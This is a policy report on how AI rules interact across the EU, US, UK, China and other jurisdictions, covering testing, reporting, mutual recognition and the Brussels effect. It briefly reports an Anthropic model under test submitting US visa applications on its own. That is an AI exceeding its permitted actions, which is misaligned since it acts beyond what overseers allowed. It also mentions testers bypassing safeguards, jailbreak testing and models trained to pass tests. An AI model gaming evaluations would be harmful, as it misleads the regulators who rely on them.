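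A developer can work out in advance how much compute it will use, but not how its model will score on a classified benchmark. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the June order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities" or give officials a deadline for telling a developer whether its model is covered. A developer that disagrees with the decision has little basis for challenging it.

Large companies may find it easier to manage several regimes at once. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration finished its review framework on 1 August but hadn't published it by early September. It had previewed the framework to selected companies, generally leaving out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish it.

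### Which version did the authorities test?

Developers often keep changing a model until its release. In the example, US officials receive the model on 16 January. Suppose the developer retrains it on 10 February to refuse more hacking requests, and again in April because Chinese officials object to some of its political answers. The three authorities would then have evidence about three different versions.

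How much this matters depends on what the developer changed. Refusal training mostly affects which requests a model refuses, so the January tests would still be fairly good evidence of the model's abilities but poor evidence of how the released version behaves. If the developer had instead trained the model further in programming, the January tests could underestimate the danger.

The regimes don't share a rule for when a change requires a new test. The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification covers only changes to AI systems after release, so it doesn't apply to a model changed before then. China has no public rule on how much retraining triggers a new filing, and the process in the June order has no step for retesting.

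By the time a slow review ends, the version reviewed can also be out of date. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access to Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Within about two weeks of that report, a group of US organisations was using Mythos 5.1.

### Classified results and trade secrets

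The developer's EU risk assessment would be better if it included US testers' findings, but the developer may not know them. Under the June order, officials share assessment results with developers only "as appropriate". If they share classified findings, the developer can't pass these on to the AI Office without US permission. Confidentiality terms could also restrict unclassified results. The order makes access subject to "use, and nondisclosure requirements" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), which the agencies and developers still have to spell out.

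The developer still has its own duties under the AI Act in the meantime. The Act exempts AI systems that companies supply exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but a model on general sale doesn't become exempt because an intelligence agency tested it. The developer would have to run its own cyber tests and report them to the AI Office. Those tests would repeat work the US government has already done, and might reveal less.

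Review also puts trade secrets at risk, because each additional copy of a model's weights must be protected from theft. The Commission can demand access to the weights and source code. A developer would probably prefer to let examiners work on its own computers, but the examiners would then depend on the developer for a faithful copy and a secure connection.

Martino Lena (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier labs. She considers this access necessary but not sufficient, because developers don't have to disclose choices such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Two authorities could therefore read similar test scores without knowing that one developer had stopped testing much earlier than the other.

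### What the hiring tool's maker needs to know

If the developer builds the hiring tool itself, it already has the evidence about the model. A separate vendor has to get that evidence from the developer. The vendor can test whether the tool's rankings are accurate and fair, but it can't easily find out what data the model was trained on, which attacks defeated the model's safeguards, or when the model will next change.

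Article 53 of the AI Act requires a model's provider to give companies that build on the model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limits, subject to trade-secret protection. The high-risk rules go further and require a written agreement on information and technical access, but they have been postponed. Until 2 December 2027, a vendor that wants full test results or advance notice of changes has to negotiate for them, and a small vendor has little bargaining power with a large lab.

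Suppose the tool shortlists 40 of every 100 men and 38 of every 100 women when the vendor tests it in February. In May the developer updates the model, and the tool then shortlists 40 men but only 30 women. The vendor is responsible for the tool's compliance in the EU, even though it changed nothing in its own software. If the developer had given it notice and early access to the new model, the vendor could have found the problem before any employer used the new rankings, when otherwise it might learn of it from a complaint.

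A vendor can also lose access to the model it builds on. On the night of the June 2026 shutdown, Amazon's cloud business said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to the two models for "all users in all regions", according to the British broadcaster LBC. Any European company that had built a product on Fable 5 lost access to it that night because of a US order about foreign nationals. A conformity assessment doesn't protect a vendor from this, so a cautious vendor would test its tool on a second model in advance.

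### Duplication and conflict

Duplicate requirements make a developer do similar work twice, though more staff or better coordination can reduce the duplication. When requirements conflict, meeting one means breaking another, so the developer has to choose which to break unless one of the governments changes or waives its requirement.

The EU's machinery rules duplicated some of the AI Act's requirements, so legislators moved machinery out of the Act's direct requirements in 2026. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute have both tested frontier models from the same American labs. That overlap may be useful, since the second group may try attacks that the first missed.

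The clearest conflict began in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An official said the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. It couldn't satisfy both governments, because the institute needs early access to models for its pre-release tests.

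The dispute lasted only a few weeks. By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither government was enforcing a binding rule, since the British tests are voluntary and the White House had only made a request. But a company that depends on US contracts and had recently faced a US export order probably found that request hard to refuse.

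The June export controls created a conflict in which only one side had legal force. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that the order cut off ENISA while some early testers, including Cisco and the security firm Dragos, kept access to a preview version. The Commission warned that measures against AI risks shouldn't discriminate against partners, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

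Anthropic narrowly avoided a worse conflict, because Commerce lifted its controls on 30 June and the Commission's power to demand access to models began on 2 August. If the two had overlapped, Anthropic would have needed a US licence to let European examiners use its models. Obeying the Commission without a licence could have brought criminal penalties in the US, and refusing could have brought an EU fine. The public record doesn't appear to contain a case in which a developer had to break one binding AI law to obey another.

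Developers can avoid some apparent conflicts between regimes by releasing different versions of a product. For example, a developer can follow China's political content rules there and release a differently trained version elsewhere, though it then has another version to test and maintain.

### Who has to hear about a danger?

None of these regimes gives developers a general duty to pass one government's warning on to all the others. Each requires developers to report to its own authorities, and most of these reporting duties concern incidents that have already happened.

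Suppose US testers find in January 2027 that the model can shut down a power grid's control system. If nobody has used it to attack a grid, this isn't yet a serious incident under the AI Act. The Act's definition requires actual harm, such as a death, serious property damage or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 55 still requires the developer to assess and reduce cyber risks. If officials have told the developer about the finding, it can't honestly give the AI Office a risk assessment that assumes the model lacks this ability. It could reproduce the finding with its own unclassified test and report the result.

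The developer would also have to reflect what it knows in the risk summaries that state laws require at release. China's filing standard has no specific test for hacking ability, so the finding might never come up there. If someone later used the model to attack a power grid, the states' reporting deadlines would start.

If the hiring tool unlawfully ranked women lower, that could be a serious incident under the AI Act, whose definition includes breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The same discrimination almost certainly wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk under California's law, which covers mass casualties and billion-dollar damage. A Californian regulator might therefore never hear about a fault that a European regulator was investigating in the same product.

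The White House task force's October instruction to report incidents doesn't mention foreign governments, although the task force expected Anthropic to inform the affected organisations and the public. The full statement calls reporting "not optional" but names no penalty (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force, is to build a reporting system to give the US government early warning of breaches and jailbreaks (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

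In the case behind that statement, an Anthropic model under test submitted one US visa application in May and 19 in August. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October, about five months after the first application.

Governments also don't have to explain their decisions to each other. Commerce didn't publish its June order, as Just Security notes, so European officials had to start assessing its effects from Anthropic's announcement. When the Commission later wanted details of OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents, it had to ask the companies.

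## Can an assessment made in one jurisdiction count in another?

A foreign assessment of an AI product can be useful evidence, but as of early December 2026 it almost never has legal force. The AI Act lets assessment bodies outside the EU do the work of notified bodies if the EU has an agreement with their country, but no agreement appears to cover the Act yet. Government institutes have jointly tested several models and found that results depend a good deal on who runs the test and how.

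Governments have several ways to bring their assessments closer together, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Tool | What it gives a second country | How far it has got for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | The same meaning for terms such as "AI system" | Widespread |
| Common test methods | Results it can compare with its own | Early work |
| Joint tests | Evidence it helped to produce | Several exercises since 2024 |
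| Common standards | The same instructions for companies in both places | International standards exist, but the EU is writing its own |
| Acceptance of another law | A company that obeys one law counts as obeying the other | Narrow clauses, such as California's on incident reports |
| Mutual recognition | A certificate from abroad is valid at home | A legal basis in the AI Act, but no agreement |

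Jurisdictions have found it easiest to agree on vocabulary. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications notes in its *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025) that the Council of Europe's AI convention defines an AI system in practically the same way as the OECD. The AI Act's definition is close to both. But the Swiss office compared 20 countries and found that, outside the EU, very few had binding AI-specific law by autumn 2024, so most of the world had no official assessment to recognise.

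The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found most of them better prepared in institutions than in technical evaluation. Its report calls for coordinated evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". Countries with few testers of their own have the most to gain from such evidence, because they must otherwise trust the conclusions of another government or the developer.

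### What the UK AI Security Institute and its partners found

Britain set up its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It can't require developers to hand over a model, but they have given it access that no customer gets. When it tested the biological safeguards of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025, OpenAI supplied versions that didn't refuse harmful requests and unpublished details of the safeguards.

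In April 2024 the British institute and CAISI's predecessor agreed to develop tests together. Their first joint examination of an unreleased model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came that autumn. The two institutes published one report but ran different hacking tests:

| Institute | New model | Best earlier model it compared |
|---|---|---|
| US, public challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
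| UK, public and private challenges (apprentice level) | 36% | 29% |

A regulator who saw only the American result would have thought the model was no better at hacking than its predecessors, while the British result suggested it was better. Neither institute had made a mistake, and the gap in the American test was only one challenge out of 40, but a third country relying on either institute alone would have got a misleadingly firm answer.

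A wider network of institutes began work in November 2024, with members including the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. Its first three exercises were mainly trials of method:

| Exercise | What the institutes tested | What they learned about testing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, invented answers and several languages | Small differences in method and in how testers set up the model changed the results |
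| February 2025 | Two open-weight models in ten languages, with over 6,000 translated prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks | Safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and automated graders weren't equally reliable throughout |
| July 2025 | AI agents, on leaking sensitive information, fraud and hacking | Agent testing was too immature for the scores to be the main result |

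The United States helped lead the first exercise but isn't among the participants named in the network's reports on the other two.

The choice of grader matters most when a law has a pass mark. China's filing standard, for example, requires at least 90 percent of a model's answers to be acceptable. If a human grader accepts 910 out of 1,000 answers and an automated grader accepts 880 of the same 1,000, the model passes only with the human grader. Two careful laboratories using the same grader could also easily disagree by chance if they tested different random samples of questions. If a model's true rate were exactly 90 percent, about 95 percent of random 1,000-question samples would give a score between 88.1 and 91.9 percent.

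Some findings apply across jurisdictions better than others. If one institute shows that a model can break into a corporate network, the model has that ability everywhere. If the institute can't get the model to do this, another team with better tools or more time might succeed. Findings about safeguards are the least likely to hold elsewhere, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Telugu. A government could therefore reasonably act on a foreign institute's warning without repeating the test, but should be slower to accept its reassurance.

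### European standards and ISO/IEC 42001

Common standards would let a company prepare once for several markets. In Europe, JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, is responsible for developing them. The European Commission says it has asked for standards in ten areas, including data quality, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. Experts join the committee through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend its meetings but don't draft the standards.

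Only one of the documents JTC 21 has published, EN 18286 on quality management, gives companies a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published documents and 35 in development. The published ones include a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, lists the other requested standards as still under development.

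The logging standard shows how tight the schedule is. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027. If the Commission took as long to cite it as it took to cite EN 18286, companies could rely on the standard from about the start of September, three months before the first high-risk requirements apply. The Commission hadn't requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

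The Commission prefers to build on international standards. Under an agreement between CEN and ISO, the international standards organisation, European committees can adopt an ISO text in full or refer to parts of it. Work done for other markets could then count in Europe, but only where the international text fits the AI Act.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, and private bodies certify companies against it. If a vendor in Chicago holds this certificate and sells a hiring tool in Germany, the certificate doesn't show that the tool complies with the rules there.

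First, the EU hasn't cited the standard in its Official Journal, so following it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Commission also considers the standard's goals and definitions out of line with the quality management system that the Act requires. ISO's management standards treat risk broadly as the effect of uncertainty, usually on the organisation's goals, while the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A vendor could manage the risk of losing customers very well and still overlook unfair treatment of job applicants.

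Also, the certificate covers the company, whereas most of the Act's high-risk requirements concern the product. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* draws this distinction between organisational practice and individual AI systems. An auditor using ISO/IEC 42001 or EN 18286 can confirm that the vendor has a procedure for testing bias without finding out whether the tool is biased.

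The Chicago vendor can reuse many of its procedures and records. Each harmonised standard that the EU cites has an annex matching its clauses to the Act's requirements, so the vendor can use the annex to EN 18286 to find what it still lacks.

### When one law accepts compliance with another

California's SB 53 allows limited acceptance of federal rules. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of serious safety incidents, can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting rules. The federal document must set reporting standards substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and it must be intended to detect, assess or reduce catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to require a report to California.

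A developer that wants to use the federal route must tell the office. From then on, it complies with the state's reporting rules as long as it meets the federal standard, and breaking that standard counts as breaking California's law. The office can withdraw the designation if the federal document no longer qualifies.

The clause covers only incident reporting, so the developer would still have to publish its safety framework and transparency reports. It also applies only to federal documents, so a report to the EU's AI Office can't replace one to California. The state has little to designate yet. The White House task force's October instruction on reporting rogue behaviour might count as guidance, but California would have to find it at least as strict as its own deadlines.

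Unlike federal pre-emption, this arrangement lets California decide whether the federal rule is good enough and reverse that decision. But state officials might learn of an incident later, or only through the federal government.

The EU has similar clauses, but none of them lets compliance with a foreign law count. The AI Act treats banks and other financial institutions as meeting most of its quality management duties if they follow the internal governance rules in EU financial law. Similarly, the EU's 2026 amendment lets the Commission limit AI Act duties for regulated products where product law protects people equally well.

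Without such a clause, a company can reuse its evidence but not the legal conclusion. *Between a rock and a hard place* (2026), by the Swiss export agency S-GE, gives the example of a Swiss hiring tool with customers in Frankfurt, Chicago and Shanghai. Employers who use the tool for candidates in New York City may need a bias audit done within the previous year. Suppose the auditor finds that the tool shortlists 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, a ratio of 0.75.

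The vendor could put that figure straight into its EU technical documentation, but it would have more to do. New York's law requires employers to publish a summary of the audit and sets no minimum ratio, while the AI Act requires the provider to look for discriminatory bias and correct it.

### Article 39 and mutual recognition

Mutual recognition goes further, because a certificate issued in one country becomes valid in the other. In the usual form, as the European Commission describes it to exporters, an assessment body in one country tests products against the other country's requirements. Such an agreement on AI between the EU and Japan would let a Japanese laboratory certify a product under EU law, so the manufacturer wouldn't need a second assessment in Europe. Complying with Japanese AI law alone still wouldn't be enough to sell the product in the EU.

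*Article 39* of the EU AI Act allows, but doesn't require, the EU to authorise bodies from other countries to assess AI systems under the Act. The EU must first conclude an agreement with the body's home country. The body must also either meet the requirements for EU notified bodies, which include independence and technical competence, or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance". *Recital 127* adds that the Commission should actively pursue such agreements, in line with the EU's commitments under world trade rules.

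Article 39 matters mainly for biometric systems and regulated products that need an outside assessor. Most providers of systems for the Act's listed uses do their own assessments, which a company in Chicago can do from Chicago. The article doesn't help with frontier models, which aren't subject to conformity assessment. A developer can show the AI Office the British institute's findings, but the office is free to disregard them.

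The EU has sector-by-sector mutual recognition agreements with Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States. The OECD's list shows that New Zealand's covers machinery, medical devices and pressure equipment, among other things, while Japan's covers electrical products, telecoms equipment and good practice in medicines and laboratories. None of the agreements appears to treat AI as a sector.

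Switzerland has the widest agreement. It covers 20 product sectors that make up 76 percent of Swiss industrial exports to the EU, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs. Switzerland and the EU signed an updated version on 2 March 2026, but MedTech Europe's *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026) said that week that it was not yet in force. S-GE warns that the existing agreement doesn't automatically extend to the AI Act's new requirements, so a Swiss manufacturer of AI-assisted diagnostic equipment may need a notified body in the EU.

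Switzerland and the EU could extend their mutual recognition agreement to cover AI Act assessments. CMS's *Switzerland to ratify Europe's landmark AI Framework Convention* lists an agreement on these assessments among the measures Switzerland might add to its own plans. The Swiss government considered copying the AI Act's approach, which could have eased access to the EU market, but chose a lighter one based on the Council of Europe's convention. Swiss laboratories could still test products against EU law, but EU bodies would have no comparable Swiss requirements to test against, so the EU would get less in return.

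The EU's decision to move machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements could make recognition easier. If the AI rules for machines become part of the machinery regulation, countries whose recognition agreements already cover machinery could add the AI rules by updating that chapter instead of negotiating a separate one. The same could happen with medical devices if the EU moves them too.

Recognition can also end for reasons unrelated to the quality of the testing. British bodies dropped off the EU's list of notified bodies after Brexit. Orgalim, which represents European technology manufacturers, says the loss of capacity has lengthened waits and raised certification costs, and it wants a new agreement with the UK. Swiss device makers lost their easy access to the EU market in 2021, when the EU declined to update the medical device chapter during a wider dispute with Switzerland.

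Medicines offer a more encouraging precedent. According to EMA's *Mutual recognition agreements (MRA)*, the EU and its partners in these agreements can rely on each other's inspections of drug factories and share information about quality defects. The EU and the US first agreed on factory inspections in 1998, but they needed years to build trust, and the arrangement began to work only in 2017, after each side had studied the other's inspectors. Each still decides for itself whether to approve a drug.

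AI regulators could copy that division. They could accept each other's checks on how securely a developer stores its model weights, for example, while each decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Belfield goes further and proposes an international agency that would grow out of the network of institutes and monitor national regimes. Countries would have a strong reason to join, because those without a certified regime couldn't import the most advanced chips.

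### Why a government might refuse

Exporters' complaints suggest that recognition would be popular with companies. ECIPE's *How Important are Mutual Recognition Agreements for Trade Facilitation?* cites a survey of more than 8,000 EU exporters, who reported over 2,300 problems with certifying their products abroad. More than 90 percent of these problems stemmed at least partly from procedures, as opposed to difficulty meeting the foreign standard. Mutual recognition is meant to remove such procedural obstacles.

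Governments often disagree about what standards AI systems should meet. China tests whether a chatbot's answers violate "socialist core values", and the EU has no reason to use the result. An EU assessment of a hiring tool reflects European discrimination law, so a government whose laws protect different groups might not accept it. Agreement should be easier on dangers that every government fears, such as AI helping someone make a pathogen.

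Governments must also trust the tester. A national institute may face pressure to be lenient when it tests its own country's leading developer, and to find fault when it tests a foreign rival. Secrecy makes it hard to dispel suspicions of either bias. If the US used a classified benchmark to conclude that a model was safe, European officials would have to accept the conclusion without seeing the questions. Even close allies can disagree, as shown by this autumn's dispute over whether US or British officials should be the first to test new models.

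A country that accepts foreign certificates also sends some of its testing business abroad. Companies that help to write a standard can steer it towards methods they already use. A complainant had pressed the Commission about the range of experts on JTC 21 before the European Ombudsman examined how the EU sets AI standards. A government whose companies had little say in a standard has some reason to hesitate before adopting it.

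### The case for keeping some differences

Nobody yet knows which AI rules work best, and uniform rules would make it harder to find out. The EU selects frontier models mainly by training compute, while the US order of June 2026 uses a test of hacking ability. If a small model turns out to be dangerous, officials will be able to see which method identified it, whereas if every country used the same compute threshold, they might all miss it.

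Different tests also make it less likely that every assessor will miss the same flaws. Suppose two institutes each miss a fifth of the serious flaws in a model. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only 4 percent. If they use the same test, they will tend to miss the same fifth, and developers may learn to train their models to pass that test. CAISI and the British institute both examined ChatGPT Agent in 2025. CAISI found security flaws that could let an attacker take over a user's session, while the British team concentrated on ways around the biological safeguards, so OpenAI could fix both kinds of problem.

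Every difference between jurisdictions' rules adds to companies' costs, which small companies can least afford. Governments also learn little from different rules if they can't compare the outcomes. If California counts an attempted break-in as an incident and another jurisdiction counts only actual damage, their totals won't show whose rules prevent more harm. It would therefore make most sense for governments to agree first on definitions, incident reports and how testers record their methods, while remaining free to choose their own tests and limits. The case for a common minimum standard is stronger for the few dangers that could cross every border, such as a model that helps to make a pathogen, because governments should not wait for a failure to learn whose limit was inadequate.

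## How do one jurisdiction's rules change laws and releases elsewhere?

Other countries have borrowed the EU AI Act's vocabulary and its way of sorting AI systems by risk, but most of the laws that resemble it leave out its checks by outside bodies. There is little evidence so far that companies apply the Act's rules worldwide, partly because the high-risk requirements don't yet apply even in Europe. The most abrupt cross-border effect of 2026 came from the US export order in June, which cut European users off from two Anthropic models overnight.

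### Two ways for rules to spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's ability to set rules that companies and governments follow far beyond its borders. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*, EU policymakers hoped the AI Act would have this effect and intended it as a blueprint for other countries. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) studied the Commission's first draft of the Act and distinguished two forms of the effect. It is "de facto" when companies sell products that meet EU rules in countries that don't require them to, and "de jure" when other governments adopt rules influenced by the EU's.

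The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has changed both company practices and laws outside the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding that 58 percent of popular websites offered American users the GDPR rights to erase their data and to move it to another service. Japan, Argentina and New Zealand are among the countries that adopted similar rules.

A company facing a strict new EU rule first decides whether to stay in the EU market. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere too. Five conditions make it more likely to do both:

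- The EU market is large, and a few multinational companies dominate the industry.
- EU rules are stricter than other countries' on at least some points.
- The EU has the expertise to write workable rules and the capacity to enforce them.
- Customers keep buying even if compliance makes the product dearer or less useful.
- Maintaining two versions costs more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

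Suppose a company earns $10 million a year from hiring software outside Europe. If it sold its EU version there, it would lose $300,000 in sales and spend $400,000 on extra compliance work, leaving $9.3 million. A separate version would avoid both losses but cost $1 million a year to maintain, leaving $9 million, so the company sells the EU version everywhere. If the separate version cost only $500,000 to maintain, the company would keep both versions.

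The cost of making a second version of an AI system for another jurisdiction depends on how early in development the two versions have to diverge. A company can leave a label off its chatbot outside Europe at almost no cost. But if a rule affects how the company trains the model, a second version may require a second training run.

Schwab and colleagues summarise a dispute about which of these cases is typical. Christoph (2026) argues that AI compliance is easier to confine to one market than privacy compliance was. Companies rebuilt their data systems for the GDPR and then had no reason to run a weaker system elsewhere, whereas an AI provider can sell the same model everywhere and give full documentation only to European customers. Iradukunda (2025) points out that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, so customising them for each market would be too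 expensive for signatories.

These arguments mostly concern different rules. A developer can limit a hiring tool's risk file to Europe, but a model trained to refuse requests about pathogens refuses them wherever it is released. Developers also use filters that run separately from the model, and they could switch those off country by country.

### How the 2022 forecast has held up

Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect was likely for medical devices, machinery, toys and some general-purpose models, and plausible for software that manages workers. They considered it unlikely for credit scoring and most government uses because those markets are mainly national. The Commission expected the high-risk class to cover 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market and the rules to add at most 6 to 10 percent to the cost of developing such systems. A study it had commissioned estimated an increase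 of up to 17 percent.

The forecasts about high-risk products remain untested because the EU has postponed the requirements for those products. Machinery is also no longer directly subject to the Act's requirements, and medical devices may follow. A company has little reason to redesign a product worldwide around duties that nobody enforces yet and that the EU might still change. The forecasts also assumed that the EU would be good at writing and enforcing its rules, and the delays in its standards count against that assumption.

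Siegmann and Anderljung expected other governments to copy parts of the EU AI Act, especially those that trade heavily with the EU. They thought China was more likely to do this than the US federal government, though California might too. China instead wrote its own rules centered on public-facing services, and Congress has passed nothing similar. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, published the same year as Siegmann and Anderljung's paper, predicted only a limited Brussels effect, which is closer to what has happened so far.

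They also considered a "Washington effect" unlikely, because they didn't expect the US to regulate more strictly than the EU. But the June export order had effects abroad without strict product rules or market pressure. Anthropic's models ran on servers controlled by American companies, so one letter to Anthropic was enough to cut off every user. A theory about which version of a product is cheapest to sell doesn't cover that kind of power.

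### Four laws that resemble the AI Act

*Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, found that few countries had imitated the EU AI Act. Peru had passed two AI laws that echo it, and only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, but Vietnam has since passed a law with risk tiers and a conformity assessment.

| Law | Tiers | Check before release | Where it stands |
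|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | "High-impact" uses, generative AI and very large models | The company's own assessment | In force since 22 January 2026, with most fines suspended |
| Vietnam's AI law | High, medium and low risk, with bans listed separately | Notice to a ministry; conformity assessment for high-risk systems, with compulsory certification for some | In force since 1 March 2026; older systems have until 2027 |
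| Brazil's bill | Banned uses and a high-risk class | The developer's preliminary assessment, which is optional | Passed by the Senate in 2024; still in the lower house in October 2026 |
| Colorado's 2024 law | High-risk decisions only | An impact assessment by the business using the system | Replaced in May 2026 before it took effect |

South Korea was the second jurisdiction, after the EU, to adopt a comprehensive AI law, according to Yoo (2026). Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the law as part of an international move towards risk-based regulation. It identifies three sets of duties: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety requirements for frontier models, and broader duties for high-impact AI. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a system can face two sets at once. Similarly, a product in the EU can be high-risk and also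 contain a model with systemic risk.

South Korea set its threshold for the largest models at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's and the same as California's, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters. Korea's criteria also include the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights.

The Korean law has no equivalent of the notified body. Companies work out for themselves whether a product is high-impact or go through a government agency, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. The government will also generally defer investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes official documents that describe the aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory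 moratorium".

Korea's government has said it will take account of AI trends in the US, the EU and Japan, according to Mondaq's *A closer look at Korea's foundational AI Act*. This suggests that the EU is only one of the models it watches. Korea's threshold is the same number as the American one, which suggests a US influence, although the match alone doesn't prove that Korea copied it.

Vietnam's law keeps more of the EU's structure. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins finds it broadly aligned with the EU's approach but simpler, because it handles banned practices separately and sorts only lawful systems into tiers. The provider classifies its own system. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam’s new Law on Artificial Intelligence* explains that the provider must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology of the result before the system goes into use. A business that buys the system inherits the classification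 and must consult the provider if it modifies the system.

Vietnam's AI law requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems before deployment and again after significant changes. The Prime Minister will issue a list of systems that need certification before use, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*. This could make Vietnam stricter than the EU, where only some biometric systems and regulated products need an outside assessor. If the list included hiring tools, for instance, a vendor would need a certificate in Vietnam for software it could assess itself in the EU.

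Vietnam's assessment duty also began 21 months before the EU's will. Systems already in use on 1 March 2026 have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law* (2026) noted in February that the government still had to issue detailed risk criteria and assessment procedures. Vietnam therefore brought its duties into force without the technical detail that the EU decided to wait for.

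Brazil is the best-documented case of EU influence. *Brazil's AI Act*, a comparison of the Brazilian and EU texts by the law firm Barbieri Advogados, reports that Brazilian legislators used the EU's AI Act as a primary reference and that several provisions can be traced to it. The Senate's text departs from the EU act by adding a chapter of individual rights, including rights to an explanation and to human involvement in important decisions. It also leaves credit scoring out of the high-risk class and caps fines at 50 million reais or 2 percent of Brazilian revenue.

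Even in Brazil, the EU didn't create the demand for an AI law. The Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, the official record of the bill's passage, shows that the Senate shelved several other bills when it approved this one in December 2024. Two dated from 2019 and one from 2020, before the European Commission proposed the AI Act.

The weakest part of the Brazilian bill is its pre-release check, an optional preliminary assessment that developers can use to find out which tier their system belongs in. The Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of digital rights groups, wants to make the assessment compulsory and argues that this wouldn't hinder innovation, because the bill already exempts research and testing. Senator Mecias de Jesus had proposed an amendment to make it clearer that the assessment is optional. The Senate's rapporteur also deleted an article that would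 have imposed a duty on developers before they released a system commercially, according to the news site Brasil de Fato.

The bill has been in the Chamber of Deputies since March 2025. A vote was scheduled for 27 May 2026 but was repeatedly postponed (TozziniFreire, *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation*, 2026). By July it had been moved to after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the Chamber was still considering the bill along with 37 related proposals (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

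Brazilian regulators have written rules for their own sectors. Since 26 August, the medical council's rules have barred AI systems from communicating diagnoses directly to patients.

Colorado's 2024 law shared the terms "high-risk" and "deployer" with the AI Act, but it dealt only with discrimination in important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. It banned no uses and required no outside assessment, but deployers had to assess a system's impact, and developers had to give them the information to do so. The legislature moved the law's start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May with a narrower law on automated decisions that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review.

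The federal government had also turned against Colorado's original law, which President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws singled out. But the state's companies and governor had wanted changes well before that order, so federal pressure can't fully explain the repeal.

Similar wording is weak evidence of copying, because governments facing the same problem often choose similar tools. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, contrasts the Brussels effect with a view of the AI Act as one of several approaches that interact in a more open-ended way. Korea fits this second view better than it fits the idea of a single global standard. Vietnam is closer to the Brussels effect, at least on paper.

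Risk tiers are easier to copy than the institutions needed to apply them. A legislature can adopt a list of high-risk uses in one vote, but outside assessment needs technical standards, trained assessors and a regulator to supervise them. Brazil's data protection authority, which would coordinate enforcement of the country's AI bill, started work only in 2020. Barbieri Advogados doubts that meaningful enforcement would begin before 2030 even if the bill had passed this year. Schwab and colleagues found the same gap beyond Brazil, with only 22 percent of the provisions they mapped in binding law.

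### Products that reached Europe late

Companies can respond to strict rules by keeping a product out of the market instead of improving it. Several well-known AI products reached Europe late, and privacy or competition law explains most of the clear cases.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Left out of a wide international launch in May 2023; arrived in July | Privacy law |
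| Meta AI, an assistant | Delayed in June 2024; arrived in March 2025 | Privacy law |
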